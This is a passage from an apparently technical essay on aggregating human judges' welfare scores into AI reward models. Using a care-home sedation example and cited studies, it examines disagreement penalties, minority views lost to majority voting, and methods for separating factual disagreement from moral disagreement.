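A penalty can also direct the search toward options that few people object to, and the majority then loses little from the veto. If the care-home model has drafted plan D (the light dose with a companion at night), which every judge scored 7, a penalty leaves its reward at 7 while lowering those of plans B and C. Zou and colleagues compared DARC-ε with choosing the answer with the highest estimated mean, using the most disputed fifth of prompts. People's average ratings favoured DARC-ε's answer on 51 prompts and the other answer on 4, with 45 ties.

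The argument is strongest when the judges who give low scores are the people who would be harmed, or speak for them. But the formula gives the same weight to a low score from someone who merely disapproves. Suppose two unmarried residents want to share a room. Four judges score sharing 9, and a fifth, who thinks it immoral, scores it 0. The four score separate rooms 4, and the fifth scores them 5. The plain average favors sharing by 7.2 to 4.2, but subtracting one SD favors separate rooms by 3.8 to 3.6. Here the penalty protects a minority's moral position at the expense of the two people the decision affects.

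A veto also protects only views that someone on the panel holds. If one person in five shares the fifth judge's values and the home draws five judges at random, about a third of panels will include nobody who shares them. Those panels will give heavy sedation a unanimous 8, and the system will recommend it with no sign of disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for estimating each subgroup's opinions from noisy ratings, and tests it on simulated minorities of 10% to 50% of annotators, with 3 to 15 annotators per item. The method needed more annotations to estimate the opinions of smaller minorities. With a 10% minority and random assignment, 73% of items with three annotators would have no minority annotator, as would 21% of items with fifteen.

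*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules by which demographic groups seem to label content as unsafe. Most groups had rules that flagged content the majority had labelled safe, and a model trained on majority labels would not learn those objections. The paper suggests adding under-represented groups' distinctive rules to the majority's, which would give these groups something close to a veto. But by design, the rules can only make content count as more unsafe. They don't help a group that thinks the majority condemns too much, perhaps because its own slang gets flagged. The penalty has the same asymmetry, since a minority can add a prohibition but cannot remove one.

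### Minority views lost before the scoring

A disagreement penalty can reflect a minority's objection only if the objection is still in the data. Developers often take a majority vote over the labels or discard disputed examples first, which removes the objection. Ali and colleagues did the latter in the full-consensus version of their training data.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied the effect of majority voting in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three online workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed test posts, the workers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. That is somewhat more than the third one would expect if disputes were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels.

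Some of these disputes seem to be about where hatred begins rather than what the post says. Workers had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed on this boundary, more than half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. But with three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues cannot rule out that a lone dissenter made a mistake.

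The researchers trained three classifiers. The first learned from majority labels, the second from the proportion of workers who chose each label, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 workers. The first two were right on about 80% of the posts workers agreed on and 58% of the disputed ones. The third did better on agreed posts (83%) and worse on disputed ones (55%). Its lower accuracy on disputed posts is weak evidence about whether modelling individuals can preserve minority views, because the researchers averaged the 106 outputs into one prediction, which let the majority dominate again.

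Any system that gives one label per post must contradict at least one worker when the workers disagree. On disputed posts, the classifiers' predictions matched a dissenting worker's label about 30% of the time. The paper reports that roughly 70% matched the majority, but that is hard to reconcile with its accuracy figures of 55% to 58% on the same posts, so some predictions probably matched no worker's label. A program that copied one of the three workers at random would match a lone dissenter 33% of the time, so the classifiers may not have been much more biased toward the majority than the workers' own labels were.

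The classifiers' confidence is stronger evidence that majority voting hides disputes. When wrong about posts on the hate/offensive boundary, the classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the version with separate outputs. If reward models behave the same way, an ensemble trained on majority labels will show little spread, so the minority will lose even its veto.

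This can happen even without noise in the labels. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with noise-free preferences. Learning different patterns of preference separately, instead of averaging them into one reward model, raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

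A developer might instead predict how each judge would score a new answer and apply the penalty to the predictions. These predictions tend to be worst for people who disagree with others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 English-language datasets. They measured each annotator's disagreement by how often other people gave the same text a different rating. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the normalized squared error of the predictions rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a 100-point scale, this adds 250 points to the mean squared error. The result held when they left out any one family of algorithms.

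The number of texts annotators had rated had no statistically significant association with the error in predicting their ratings. If that holds for welfare judgments, a developer can't assume that asking a dissenter more questions will make her as predictable as everyone else. But the study is correlational, and careless annotators could also contribute to the pattern, since someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others and no algorithm can predict her well. The datasets also include tasks such as rating politeness and sentiment, where an unusual answer need not reflect an unusual moral view. The study therefore shows that algorithms predict people with popular opinions better, but not how much of the difference comes from minority values.

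The direction of the errors affects the penalty. If an algorithm pulls a dissenter's predicted scores toward the average, the spread shrinks, which reduces both the penalty on plan C and the dissenter's protection from heavy sedation. Lowmanstone and colleagues report the size of the errors but not whether they lean toward the majority.

### Tests on minority groups

The closest thing to a direct test concerns the rule that takes the minimum. MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method, learns a separate reward model for each group of people and trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examines how this method behaves when that group is small. In one experiment, a model completed film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly that the reviews were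 positive.

The minority's average score fell from 0.673 at a minority share of 20% to 0.647 at 10%, 0.628 at 5% and 0.590 at 1%. When the same rule used the groups' true preferences instead of learned estimates, the minority scored 0.808. Most of the loss therefore came from having too little data to learn what the minority wanted. Using the minimum can help the worst-off group only to the extent that the reward model correctly estimates what would raise that group's score.

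A second experiment used mathematics problems, with a minority that wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The results were less regular. The minority scored 0.239 at a share of 1%, 0.137 at 5%, 0.194 at 10% and about 0.3 at 15% and 20%, compared with 0.415 under its true preferences. Both experiments concerned style and used software in place of people. They show that the minimum serves small groups poorly when data are scarce. Neither included a plain average for comparison, so they do not show whether those groups would have done better or worse without the minimum.

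Srewa and colleagues used survey answers from real groups, including countries and sections of the US population. They rewarded a model for matching the distribution of answers that another model predicted for each group. They compared three ways to combine the groups' rewards, using the average, the minimum or a rule that adjusts the groups' weights during training. In most settings, the worst-matched group did worse under the minimum than under the adjustable rule, because the minimum uses only the lowest group's reward at each step. In one exception, the minimum gave the worst-matched group a slightly higher score (0.294 against 0.285), but the average over all groups was lower (0.434 against 0.499). The worst-matched group may not be a minority. Among eight US groups that the paper examines more closely, men scored lowest under the adjustable rule.

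No published experiment appears to have trained a model on mean minus SD, or a similar lower-bound reward, and then measured the effect on people with minority moral views. Zou and colleagues come close with their human ratings, but they leave risk control for particular groups to future work. The negative weight on a minority's gains follows from the formula, but how often it changes what a trained model does is unknown. Finding out would require scoring each judge's satisfaction separately before and after training, because the average can rise while the dissenters' scores fall.

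## Ways to measure factual and moral disagreement separately

No formula applied to the care-home panel's fifteen scores can reveal whether the fifth judge is worried about terror or about lucidity. To find out, a developer has to change something, such as what the judges know, and see whether the spread changes too. A procedure for doing this removes one cause of disagreement at a time:

1. Have each judge score the same plans several times, in identical and in equivalent wordings. The variation within each judge's scores is random error.
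2. Anchor the scale, so that a given number means the same thing from every judge.
3. Give every judge the same account of what each plan will do, and have them score again. The drop in spread measures disagreement about facts.
4. Tell every judge to use the same theory of welfare, and have them score once more. The further drop measures disagreement about what welfare is, and any spread beyond random error has some other cause.

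Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, though apparently never all four on one welfare panel.

### The four steps in practice

Measuring a language-model judge's random errors requires scoring reworded versions of a text, not only identical repeats. In the travel-planning experiment of Zheng and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash gave the same text the same score every time, so repetition alone would suggest that it makes no random errors. But when the researchers changed only the order in which a plan discussed its three travellers, the score rose from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Another model's scores for five such orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. Rewording also makes it harder for human judges to repeat a remembered score. The new wording must not change the facts, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model list each plan's facts and which of each traveller's requirements it did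 and did not meet, and they based every new wording on that list.

To anchor the scale, the developer can add two reference cases that every judge should rank the same way, whatever her theory of welfare. In the good case, the resident is comfortable, awake and spending the day as she wishes with her daughter. In the bad case, she is in pain, frightened and alone. If a judge scores these cases r_high and r_low, her score r for a plan becomes

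r′ = 10 × (r − r_low) / (r_high − r_low)

If a cautious judge scores the two references 2 and 8 and a plan 6.5, the plan's adjusted score is 7.5. Benjamin and colleagues use calibration questions for the same purpose. Like standardizing, the formula can remove real differences in how much judges think is at stake.

The shared account in step 3 should cover anything judges might otherwise assume, including the drug's effects, the night staffing and how long the resident is likely to live. It should give probabilities where the facts are uncertain. Judges should read it and rescore alone, because group discussion can also narrow the spread by putting pressure on dissenters. Afterwards, the developer should ask each judge what she now expects to happen under each plan. A judge who doubts the account will keep scoring by her own beliefs, and her doubt will look like a moral difference. Conditional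 questions can help, since a judge who thinks the drug causes terror can still say how good heavy sedation would be if it didn't.

In step 4, the developer might tell the judges to count only how pleasant or unpleasant the resident's days feel to her. In the lucidity story, the fifth judge should then give heavy sedation an 8, as her colleagues do. If the judge keeps her 0, she objects for another reason, perhaps because the resident hasn't consented or because of what the plan does to the daughter. The developer can test for this by also telling the judges whose welfare counts and how much.

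The judges in step 4 are only following an instruction, so their agreement doesn't mean that they have settled anything. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds and small pilot studies to reduce errors in rating tasks, but warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. They retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were and, in pursuit of agreement, ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. A welfare panel could likewise agree perfectly by applying a definition that none of its members thinks is right.

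### The crossed model

If every judge scores every plan, the developer can write each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + option + judge + option-by-judge + error

The option term is how far a plan's average score lies above or below the overall mean. The judge term is how lenient or harsh a judge is across all the plans. The option-by-judge term is how much a judge's score for one plan consistently differs from what the other terms predict, and the error is the part of her score that changes when she scores that plan again.

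In the care home, the overall mean is 5.53 and the fifth judge averages 5, so she is slightly harsh. Heavy sedation averages 6.4, so her predicted score for it, after subtracting 0.53 for harshness, is 5.87, but she gave it a 0. Over all fifteen scores, differences in harshness account for about 1% of the squared deviations from the plans' averages, and option-by-judge interaction and error account for the other 99%.

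Moral views mostly show up in the option-by-judge term, because they usually raise a judge's scores for some options and lower them for others. Stable differences in belief and differences in how widely judges spread their scores have the same effect. In the terror story, the fifth judge's belief about the drug produces the same terms as her values do in the lucidity story. The crossed model can therefore separate stable differences from random ones, but it needs the new information in step 3 to separate beliefs from values. Moral views can also end up in the judge term if all the options share something that a judge objects to. For example, if every menu contains meat, a judge who thinks eating meat is wrong will look like a harsh scorer.

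The model belongs to generalizability theory, a framework for dividing the variance of scores among its sources that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Separating the option-by-judge component from error requires each judge to score the same option more than once. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* shows how much variance can remain unseparated without repeated scores. Reviewers read the case notes of patients who had died and rated how preventable each death was. Differences between cases explained 22–27% of the variance, and differences in the reviewers' general severity explained 7–17%. The remaining 58–71% combined disagreement about particular cases with the variation that would appear if the same reviewer read the same notes twice.

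Studies of language-model judges face the same problem. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has only one score for each combination of patient, judge model, prompt template and other conditions, so it can't separate the interaction among all these factors from error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which examines how many questions a test of AI systems needs, avoids this problem by running every combination three times.

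Generalizability theory does not dictate which terms count as error, because that depends on what the developer wants to measure. If she wants to compare the plans' average scores, the option-by-judge term is a source of error. With J judges who each score k times, the error variance of a plan's average is

(option-by-judge variance + error variance / k) / J

If the option-by-judge variance is 9 and the error variance is 1, five judges scoring once give an average score whose error has a variance of 2. If each of them scored a hundred times, that variance would still be about 1.8, while ten judges scoring once would reduce it to 1. *Ask Which, Not How Good* similarly finds that only adding judges, not test questions, reduces the effect of judges who favour particular systems. But if the developer wants to know what each judge thinks, she is trying to measure the option-by-judge term itself.

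### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use similar categories in *Noise*, their book about unwanted variation in professional judgments. The examples here come from strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

| Term in the crossed model | Name in *Noise* | Example | Possible causes on a welfare panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Level noise | Some judges give harsher sentences overall | Leniency, or an objection to something all options share |
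| Option-by-judge | Stable pattern noise | Underwriters price one particular policy differently | Moral views, beliefs, stretching of the scale |
| Error | Occasion noise | A radiologist reads one mammogram differently on different days | Mood, inattention, wording |

Kahneman and his co-authors count stable pattern differences as noise because they study judgments that have a target. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman defines bias as the average of error and noise as the variability of error. Both definitions require a correct answer, which exists for a mammogram and in the terror story. In the lucidity story, the fifth judge's moral view would count as noise under these definitions, and a care home that set out to reduce noise would try to train her to give up that view.

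*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applies these categories to the labels in two benchmarks and finds substantial noise in both. Treating differences between labelers as noise is reasonable when the questions are about common sense and the benchmark needs one right answer to each. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation and treats the systematic part as something a model can learn. But systematic variation includes stable mistakes as well as moral views.

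### A worked example

Suppose 500 judges each score heavy sedation, and the variance of their scores is 10. The developer then takes two more measurements.

| Measurement | Variance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First scores | 10 | Total spread |
| Repeated scores from the same judge | 1 | Random error is 1, so stable differences are 9 |
| Scores after everyone reads the same account | 4 | Sharing the facts removed 6 |
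| The same scores, minus random error | 3 | Values, plus any unanchored scale use |

Of the total spread, 1 therefore comes from error, 6 from disagreement about facts, and 3 from differences in values and scale use. If the developer skipped step 2, part of the 3 may come from judges who stretch the scale rather than from value disagreement.

The calculation assumes that random error stays at 1 after the briefing. A clear briefing may make judges more consistent as well as better informed, so the developer should repeat some items afterwards to re-measure the error. If random error fell to 0.5, the stable spread would be 3.5, and facts would account for 5.5 of the drop of 6 and greater consistency for 0.5.

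Beliefs and values can also go together. Suppose the judges who care most about lucidity are also the likeliest to think the drug causes terror. Both reasons lower their scores for heavy sedation, so the spread is larger than it would be if the two were unrelated. If F is what a judge's beliefs add to her score and V is what her moral view adds, the stable variance is

Var(F) + Var(V) + 2 × Cov(F, V)

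Sharing the facts removes both Var(F) and the covariance term, so the 6 might be 4 from beliefs alone and 2 from the covariance. If beliefs and values tend to have opposite effects, the covariance is negative, and sharing the facts can widen the spread. A developer who saw that might wrongly conclude that the briefing had failed.

The panel has to be large because small panels estimate variance very imprecisely. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured variance of 10 from 500 judges has a 95% confidence interval of about 8.9 to 11.4. With five judges, the interval would start at 3.6 and extend past 25, the largest variance possible on a scale from 0 to 10.

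### When facts and values interact

So far, the contributions of beliefs and values have added up, but often they multiply. Suppose judges score plan C (no sedation) by multiplying the number of lucid hours they expect it to give the resident each day by the value they put on each hour. Half the panel expects one hour and half expects three. Within each half, equal numbers of judges value an hour at 1 point and at 3 points.

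| Expected hours | Value per hour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |

The variance is 9. If the developer first tells everyone to expect two hours, the scores become 2 and 6 and the variance falls to 4, so facts seem to account for 5 and values for 4. If she first tells everyone to value an hour at 2 points, the variance also falls to 4, but now values seem to account for 5 and facts for 4. The results differ because one point of variance comes from the combination of the two, and it is counted under whichever disagreement she removes first.

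The content of the shared account matters even more than the order. If it leads judges to expect one hour, the remaining variance is 1, and the dispute looks almost entirely factual. If it leads them to expect three hours, the scores are 3 and 9, and the variance is still 9. The dispute then looks entirely moral, although half the judges had just learned they were wrong about the facts.

For a welfare reward, it is better to share the facts first, because value disagreement is defined as the disagreement that remains when judges agree on the facts. But the measured disagreement applies only to the facts in the account. If heavy sedation causes constant terror, judges who care about comfort and judges who care about lucidity will both score it near 0, so their different values will produce little spread. If the drug brings calm, their scores will be far apart. When the evidence is uncertain,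 the developer should have the panel score the plans under each plausible account. She could also randomly assign judges to receive the account, the theory of welfare, both or neither, to measure how much facts and values interact.

### A test for whether better measurement would help

Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, classify conflicts between two values inside one AI system by whether better measurement would end them. For example, a medical chatbot may have to choose between stating a risk bluntly and framing it to cause less distress. They say two values conflict when the system cannot improve one by more than a set amount without worsening the other by more than a set amount. If better measurement would end the conflict, engineers should fix the measurement. Otherwise, the system needs an explicit policy for the trade-off, and someone has to take responsibility for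 that policy.

In the test, the system re-examines the conflict with better evidence, then with narrower uncertainty about its estimates, and finally with stress tests of whether its scores measure the intended values. A conflict that remains after all three counts as moral. Stress tests would be a useful addition to the four-step procedure, because a whole panel can share a bad measure, such as how calm patients' faces look.

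When the system cannot classify a conflict with confidence, Hughes and Nguyen have it treat the conflict as moral and record its uncertainty. This stops engineers from dismissing a moral dispute as a faulty measurement. In the terror story, however, the care home could start weighing moral views before anyone has checked the patients' heart rates. Recording the uncertainty would help only if somebody later looked for the evidence.

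A yes-or-no test also works poorly when a dispute is both factual and moral. In the worked example, sharing the facts removes two-thirds of the stable spread, but some conflict remains, so the test could class the whole dispute as moral.

Hughes and Nguyen provide a small benchmark with five types of conflict, but it checks only whether a system behaves as their framework prescribes. They leave comparing it with people's moral judgments to future work, so nobody yet knows how often the test classifies real disputes correctly.

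### Judges who find several scores acceptable

A judge with steady views may still find several scores reasonable and have to pick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) therefore compare forced choice with "response sets", in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

If half of a group calls a comment toxic and half doesn't, the forced choices look the same whether each half thinks the other is wrong or everybody finds both answers reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the researchers describe how such choices arise:

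O = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who would consistently endorse each set of answers, E describes their mistakes, F describes how they pick one answer from a set, and O gives the shares of forced choices the researcher sees. The paper proves that even if raters never make mistakes, nobody can recover θ from O unless the options include one for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

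A welfare panel could ask each judge for the lowest and highest scores she would accept. Suppose the four judges who gave plan C a 4 would accept anything from 3 to 7, and the fifth, who gave it a 10, would accept 7 or higher. All five would then accept a 7, even though their original scores had an SD of 2.4. If the four would accept 6 to 9 for heavy sedation and the fifth only 0 or 1, no score would be acceptable to all five, and the dispute about that plan would be much firmer.

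The way raters answer can affect which language model a developer trusts as a judge. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The size of such a gap can depend heavily on how many answers raters find acceptable. In the earlier version of the paper, the toxicity data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which people who had not called a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. At rates of 20% or less, choosing by forced-choice agreement still selected the best of five models for deciding which comments to block. At 30%, it selected a model that matched the human raters' decisions on 55% of comments, while the best model matched them on 84%.

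Response sets show how firmly people disagree, but not why, so the panel would still need to share the facts.

### Inferring the cause from reasons and past labels

Repeated scoring and briefings cost money, so some researchers try to infer the cause of a disagreement from judges' reasons or from existing labels.

*TruthSplit* (2026) uses language models to trace each perspective on an argument from its core values through its beliefs and interpretation to its conclusion, and to mark where the perspectives diverge. In the lucidity story, they would diverge at the core values, and in the terror story at the beliefs. The system also sorts disagreements into conflicts of value and differences in definitions, assumptions or priorities. But its category for assumptions includes both empirical and moral ones, so a developer who wants to separate facts from values would have to split that category.

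*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) treats a dispute as probably moral if several AI agents reason alike but reach different conclusions, and treats the case as probably ambiguous if their reasoning differs too. On a scale from 0 to 1, human annotators' disagreement averaged 0.782 in the 76 cases of the first type and 0.751 in the 382 cases of the second. People disagree a lot in both types, but these averages can't show that the causes differ. The rule would also misclassify some moral disputes as ambiguity, for example if a hedonist and a desire theorist gave quite different reasons for conflicting verdicts on sedation.

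*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* relies on annotators' labels alone, partly because people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. The researchers listed 483 concepts related to safety, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones each text contained. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels to learn which concepts led that person to call a text unsafe. Because every model uses the same concepts marked in each text, the researchers argue that differences between the models reflect how people weigh the content. But annotators may still understand the same text differently. Someone who doesn't recognize a slang word for a drug will look the same as someone who knows the word and doesn't mind it.

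General measures of uncertainty don't separate factual from moral disagreement either. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained a classifier on Reddit comments that several people had labelled with emotions. They divided its uncertainty into ambiguity in the data (aleatoric) and lack of knowledge in the model (epistemic). Across emotions, the aleatoric part had a correlation of 0.49 with how often annotators disagreed (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.78). It therefore tracks disagreement to some extent, but it would not distinguish annotators who misread the comments from those who understood emotions differently.

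### Separating welfare estimates from weights

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate a judge's estimates of how well each person fares from the weights the judge gives each person. Starting from their ideal reward, the weighted sum R = Σ w_i u_i, they describe a judge's actual score as

Σ (w_i + η_i)(u_i + δ_i) + ε

where δ_i is the error in the judge's estimate of how well person i fares, η_i is the drift in that person's weight, and ε is any remaining error. If the three types of error are independent and average out to zero, and the δ_i are also independent of one another, the variance of the score is

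Σ w_i² Var(δ_i) + Var(Σ η_i u_i) + Var(ε) + a small cross term

The first part comes from misjudging people's welfare, the second from drifting weights, and the third from everything else. Drifting weights matter only when some people fare better than others. If two travellers' satisfaction scores are 9 and 1, moving 5 percentage points of weight from one to the other changes the total by 0.4, but if both scores are 5, the total stays the same.

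The drift is the change in the weights that Gemini-3-Flash stated for the travellers when only the wording of a plan differed. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues wrote 60 travel plans covering five real requests, four group sizes and three levels of quality. They reworded each plan 55 times, five times for each of 11 types of change, and also scored the original wording five times.

| Travellers | Share of score variance from drifting weights | Average shift in score, as a share of the SD | Shift at the 95th percentile |
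|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 9.4% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 10.7% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 5.3% | 14.4% | 37.9% |

Drifting weights thus cause only 2–7% of the variance, though with eight travellers they move the score by 14% of an SD on average. Variance depends on the square of each shift, so a shift of 14% of an SD contributes only about 2% of the variance. In one plan for five people, the judge moved weight from three fairly satisfied travellers to two very dissatisfied ones, which lowered the score by 0.69 points.

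The SD in these figures measures how much scores vary across rewordings of one plan. GRPO compares different plans, and if their quality differs widely, a shift of this size will rarely change their order. The table shows that weights drift, but not how often the drift would make training reward the wrong plan.

Averaging many scores from the same judge would remove the random drift but leave the judge's average weights unchanged. Zheng and colleagues point out that these weights may differ from the ones the designer wants. They also argue that a rubric does not avoid the problem. A judge who scores how well a plan meets the group's requirements still has to decide whose requirements matter most.

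Their solution, DecompR, sets the weights before the judge sees any plan. A separate evaluation then estimates how well the plan serves each traveller, using tools and programmed checks for matters such as prices and budgets where possible. The weights follow an idea from bargaining theory, that people who give up more by joining the group should count for more. Calculating each person's sacrifice would be expensive, so DecompR uses a difficulty score d_i, which rises with the number and strictness of a traveller's requirements and with how much they conflict with other people's. The weights are

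w_i = exp(d_i / τ) / Σ exp(d_j / τ)

where τ controls how much the weights differ. A large τ makes them nearly equal.

Zheng and colleagues used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 6,000 requests, once with each of four rewards, and tested the resulting models on 650 other tasks.

| Reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
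| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| No GRPO training | 6.17 | 48.11 |

DecompR was the only reward that improved both utility and fairness over the starting model. Its fairness lead over the single overall score rose from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, but its utility lead fell from 11.2% to 5.8%. The paper's claim that DecompR's advantage grows as tasks get harder is therefore true only of fairness.

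The results also don't show which part of DecompR helped. It differs from the other rewards in its fixed weights, its separate evaluation of each traveller and its programmed checks. The researchers did not train a model with the same evaluations and equal weights. In their tests of scoring stability, equal weights did about as well as DecompR's. With eight travellers, the variance caused by rewording was 0.72 with equal weights, 0.75 with DecompR's and 0.96 with weights chosen by the judge. Drift alone probably can't explain the higher variance with the judge's weights, since it causes only about 5% of the variance with eight travellers. More even weights also let errors in the travellers' satisfaction scores cancel out.

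DecompR sets the moral weights but does not justify them, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its weights "may not be uniquely correct". In their illustration, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3 and satisfaction levels of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With τ = 2, the most demanding traveller gets 67% of the weight, and the plan's reward is 0.55. With equal weights, it would be 0.72. With τ = 5, the value they used in training, that traveller would get 47% of the weight. Zheng and colleagues discuss τ as a balance between keeping scores stable and distinguishing travellers from one another, but the choice also affects how much a demanding person counts compared with an easy-going one. Travellers could gain influence by listing more requirements.

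Fixed weights make that decision visible, so people can argue about it before training starts. But they settle only how much each person counts, not what is good for each person. If only the resident's welfare is at stake in the lucidity story, DecompR would give her a weight of 1, and the judges' entire dispute would still affect the estimate of her welfare.

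## Limits on telling the two apart

A developer may try to estimate the spread from existing records instead of briefing a panel. Most of these records are comparisons in which someone chose between two answers. A standard reward model learns one score per answer from such choices, and it can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. If 62% of people prefer heavy sedation (plan B) to no sedation (plan C), B gets a slightly higher score. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the plans nearly equal or people hold strong and opposite opinions.

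### What comparisons leave open

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine reward models that learn two numbers for each answer, a mean r and an SD s. These models assume that people's scores for an answer follow a bell curve. The predicted probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = Φ((r_1 − r_2) / √(s_1² + s_2²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot fix both numbers. Adding the same amount to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying every mean and every SD by the same positive number.

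Multiplying both means and both SDs by the same positive number doesn't change the formula's prediction. With the care-home panel's figures for plans B and C, the formula divides the gap of 1.2 between the means by 4 to get 0.3, and so predicts that 62% of people prefer B. If both means and both SDs were ten times smaller, it would divide 0.12 by 0.4 and give the same prediction. The penalties below use λ = 1.

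| | Original numbers | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| B: mean and SD | 6.4 and 3.2 | 0.64 and 0.32 |
| C: mean and SD | 5.2 and 2.4 | 0.52 and 0.24 |
| People who prefer B | 62% | 62% |
| Mean minus SD | B wins, 3.2 to 2.8 | B wins, 0.32 to 0.28 |
| Mean minus variance | C wins, −0.6 to −3.8 | B wins, 0.54 to 0.46 |

Ranking the plans by mean minus SD gives the same order in both columns, but ranking them by mean minus variance reverses the order between columns because that score depends on the scoring scale. A rule that abstains whenever the SD exceeds 1 would drop both plans in the first column and neither in the second. The developer cannot learn which column is right by collecting more comparisons, so she cannot set a variance penalty or an abstention threshold from comparisons alone.

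Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two fixed quality thresholds, τ_1 and τ_2, and recording whether each answer reaches them. Let q_1 and q_2 be the shares of people who think it does, and let z_1 and z_2 be the points on the standard bell curve that match those shares. Then

s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2)

r = τ_1 + s × z_1

Suppose 77% of people rate heavy sedation at least 4 and 31% rate it at least 8. On a standard normal curve, these shares correspond to about 0.75 and −0.5, so the SD is 4/1.25 = 3.2 and the mean is 4 + 3.2 × 0.75 = 6.4. If the smaller numbers were right, almost nobody would have given heavy sedation a 4.

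The thresholds set the units of the spread but don't identify its cause. In the terror story and the lucidity story, the same judges reach the same thresholds, so the formulas give the same SD for both. A bell curve also describes a panel with two camps poorly. Four of the five care-home judges gave heavy sedation an 8 and one gave it a 0, so the same 80% reach both the threshold of 4 and the threshold of 8. Then z_1 equals z_2, and the SD formula divides by zero.

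In experiments on four datasets where people's preferences diverge, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the added labels improved the reward models and the answers produced when those models were used for selection or training. However, the labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, because preference datasets often lack quality ratings for single answers. The researchers set the thresholds at chosen percentiles of those scores. The SDs therefore depend on how the scoring models rate answers, and the experiments are weak evidence that the SDs match how much people's welfare judgments differ.

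### Beliefs and values in one judge's choices

Studying one judge at a time raises an older problem, familiar from economics, where beliefs are often inferred from bets. Someone who would rather win $10 if it rains than $10 if it is sunny presumably thinks rain is more likely, provided $10 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. When the worth of an outcome depends on circumstances, economists speak of state-dependent utility. The economist Jacques Drèze, who worked on the problem from his 1958 dissertation onward, explains that choices then reveal only the product of a probability and a value.

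For example, suppose a resident is about to start a new drug that may frighten her, and the home can promise visits from a companion that depend on how she reacts. A judge thinks one visit if the resident is frightened is exactly as good a promise as three visits if she is calm. Let p be the probability the judge gives to fear, a the value of a visit to a frightened resident, and b the value of a visit to a calm one. Her choice shows that

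p × a = 3 × (1 − p) × b

Many combinations of belief and value satisfy this equation.

| Judge | Probability of fear | Value of a visit in fear, compared with a calm visit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | the same |
| Second | 50% | 3 times as much |
| Third | 25% | 9 times as much |

If each extra visit is worth as much as the last, these three judges will make the same choice between any two promises of this kind, so more choices between numbers of visits would not distinguish them. One of them expects the drug to frighten the resident, and another thinks that unlikely but cares far more about company if the resident is frightened.

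Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. A care home might likewise want to combine a pharmacologist's beliefs about a drug with the resident's own values, but it would first have to separate each person's beliefs from their values.

One solution is to ask people what they would choose under imaginary probabilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derive a person's beliefs and values together from her actual preferences and her preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution, which must be consistent with each other. If the three judges imagine that the chance of fear is 50%, they will trade one visit in fear for one, three and nine calm visits respectively. We can infer their values from those answers, and then their beliefs from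 their original choices.

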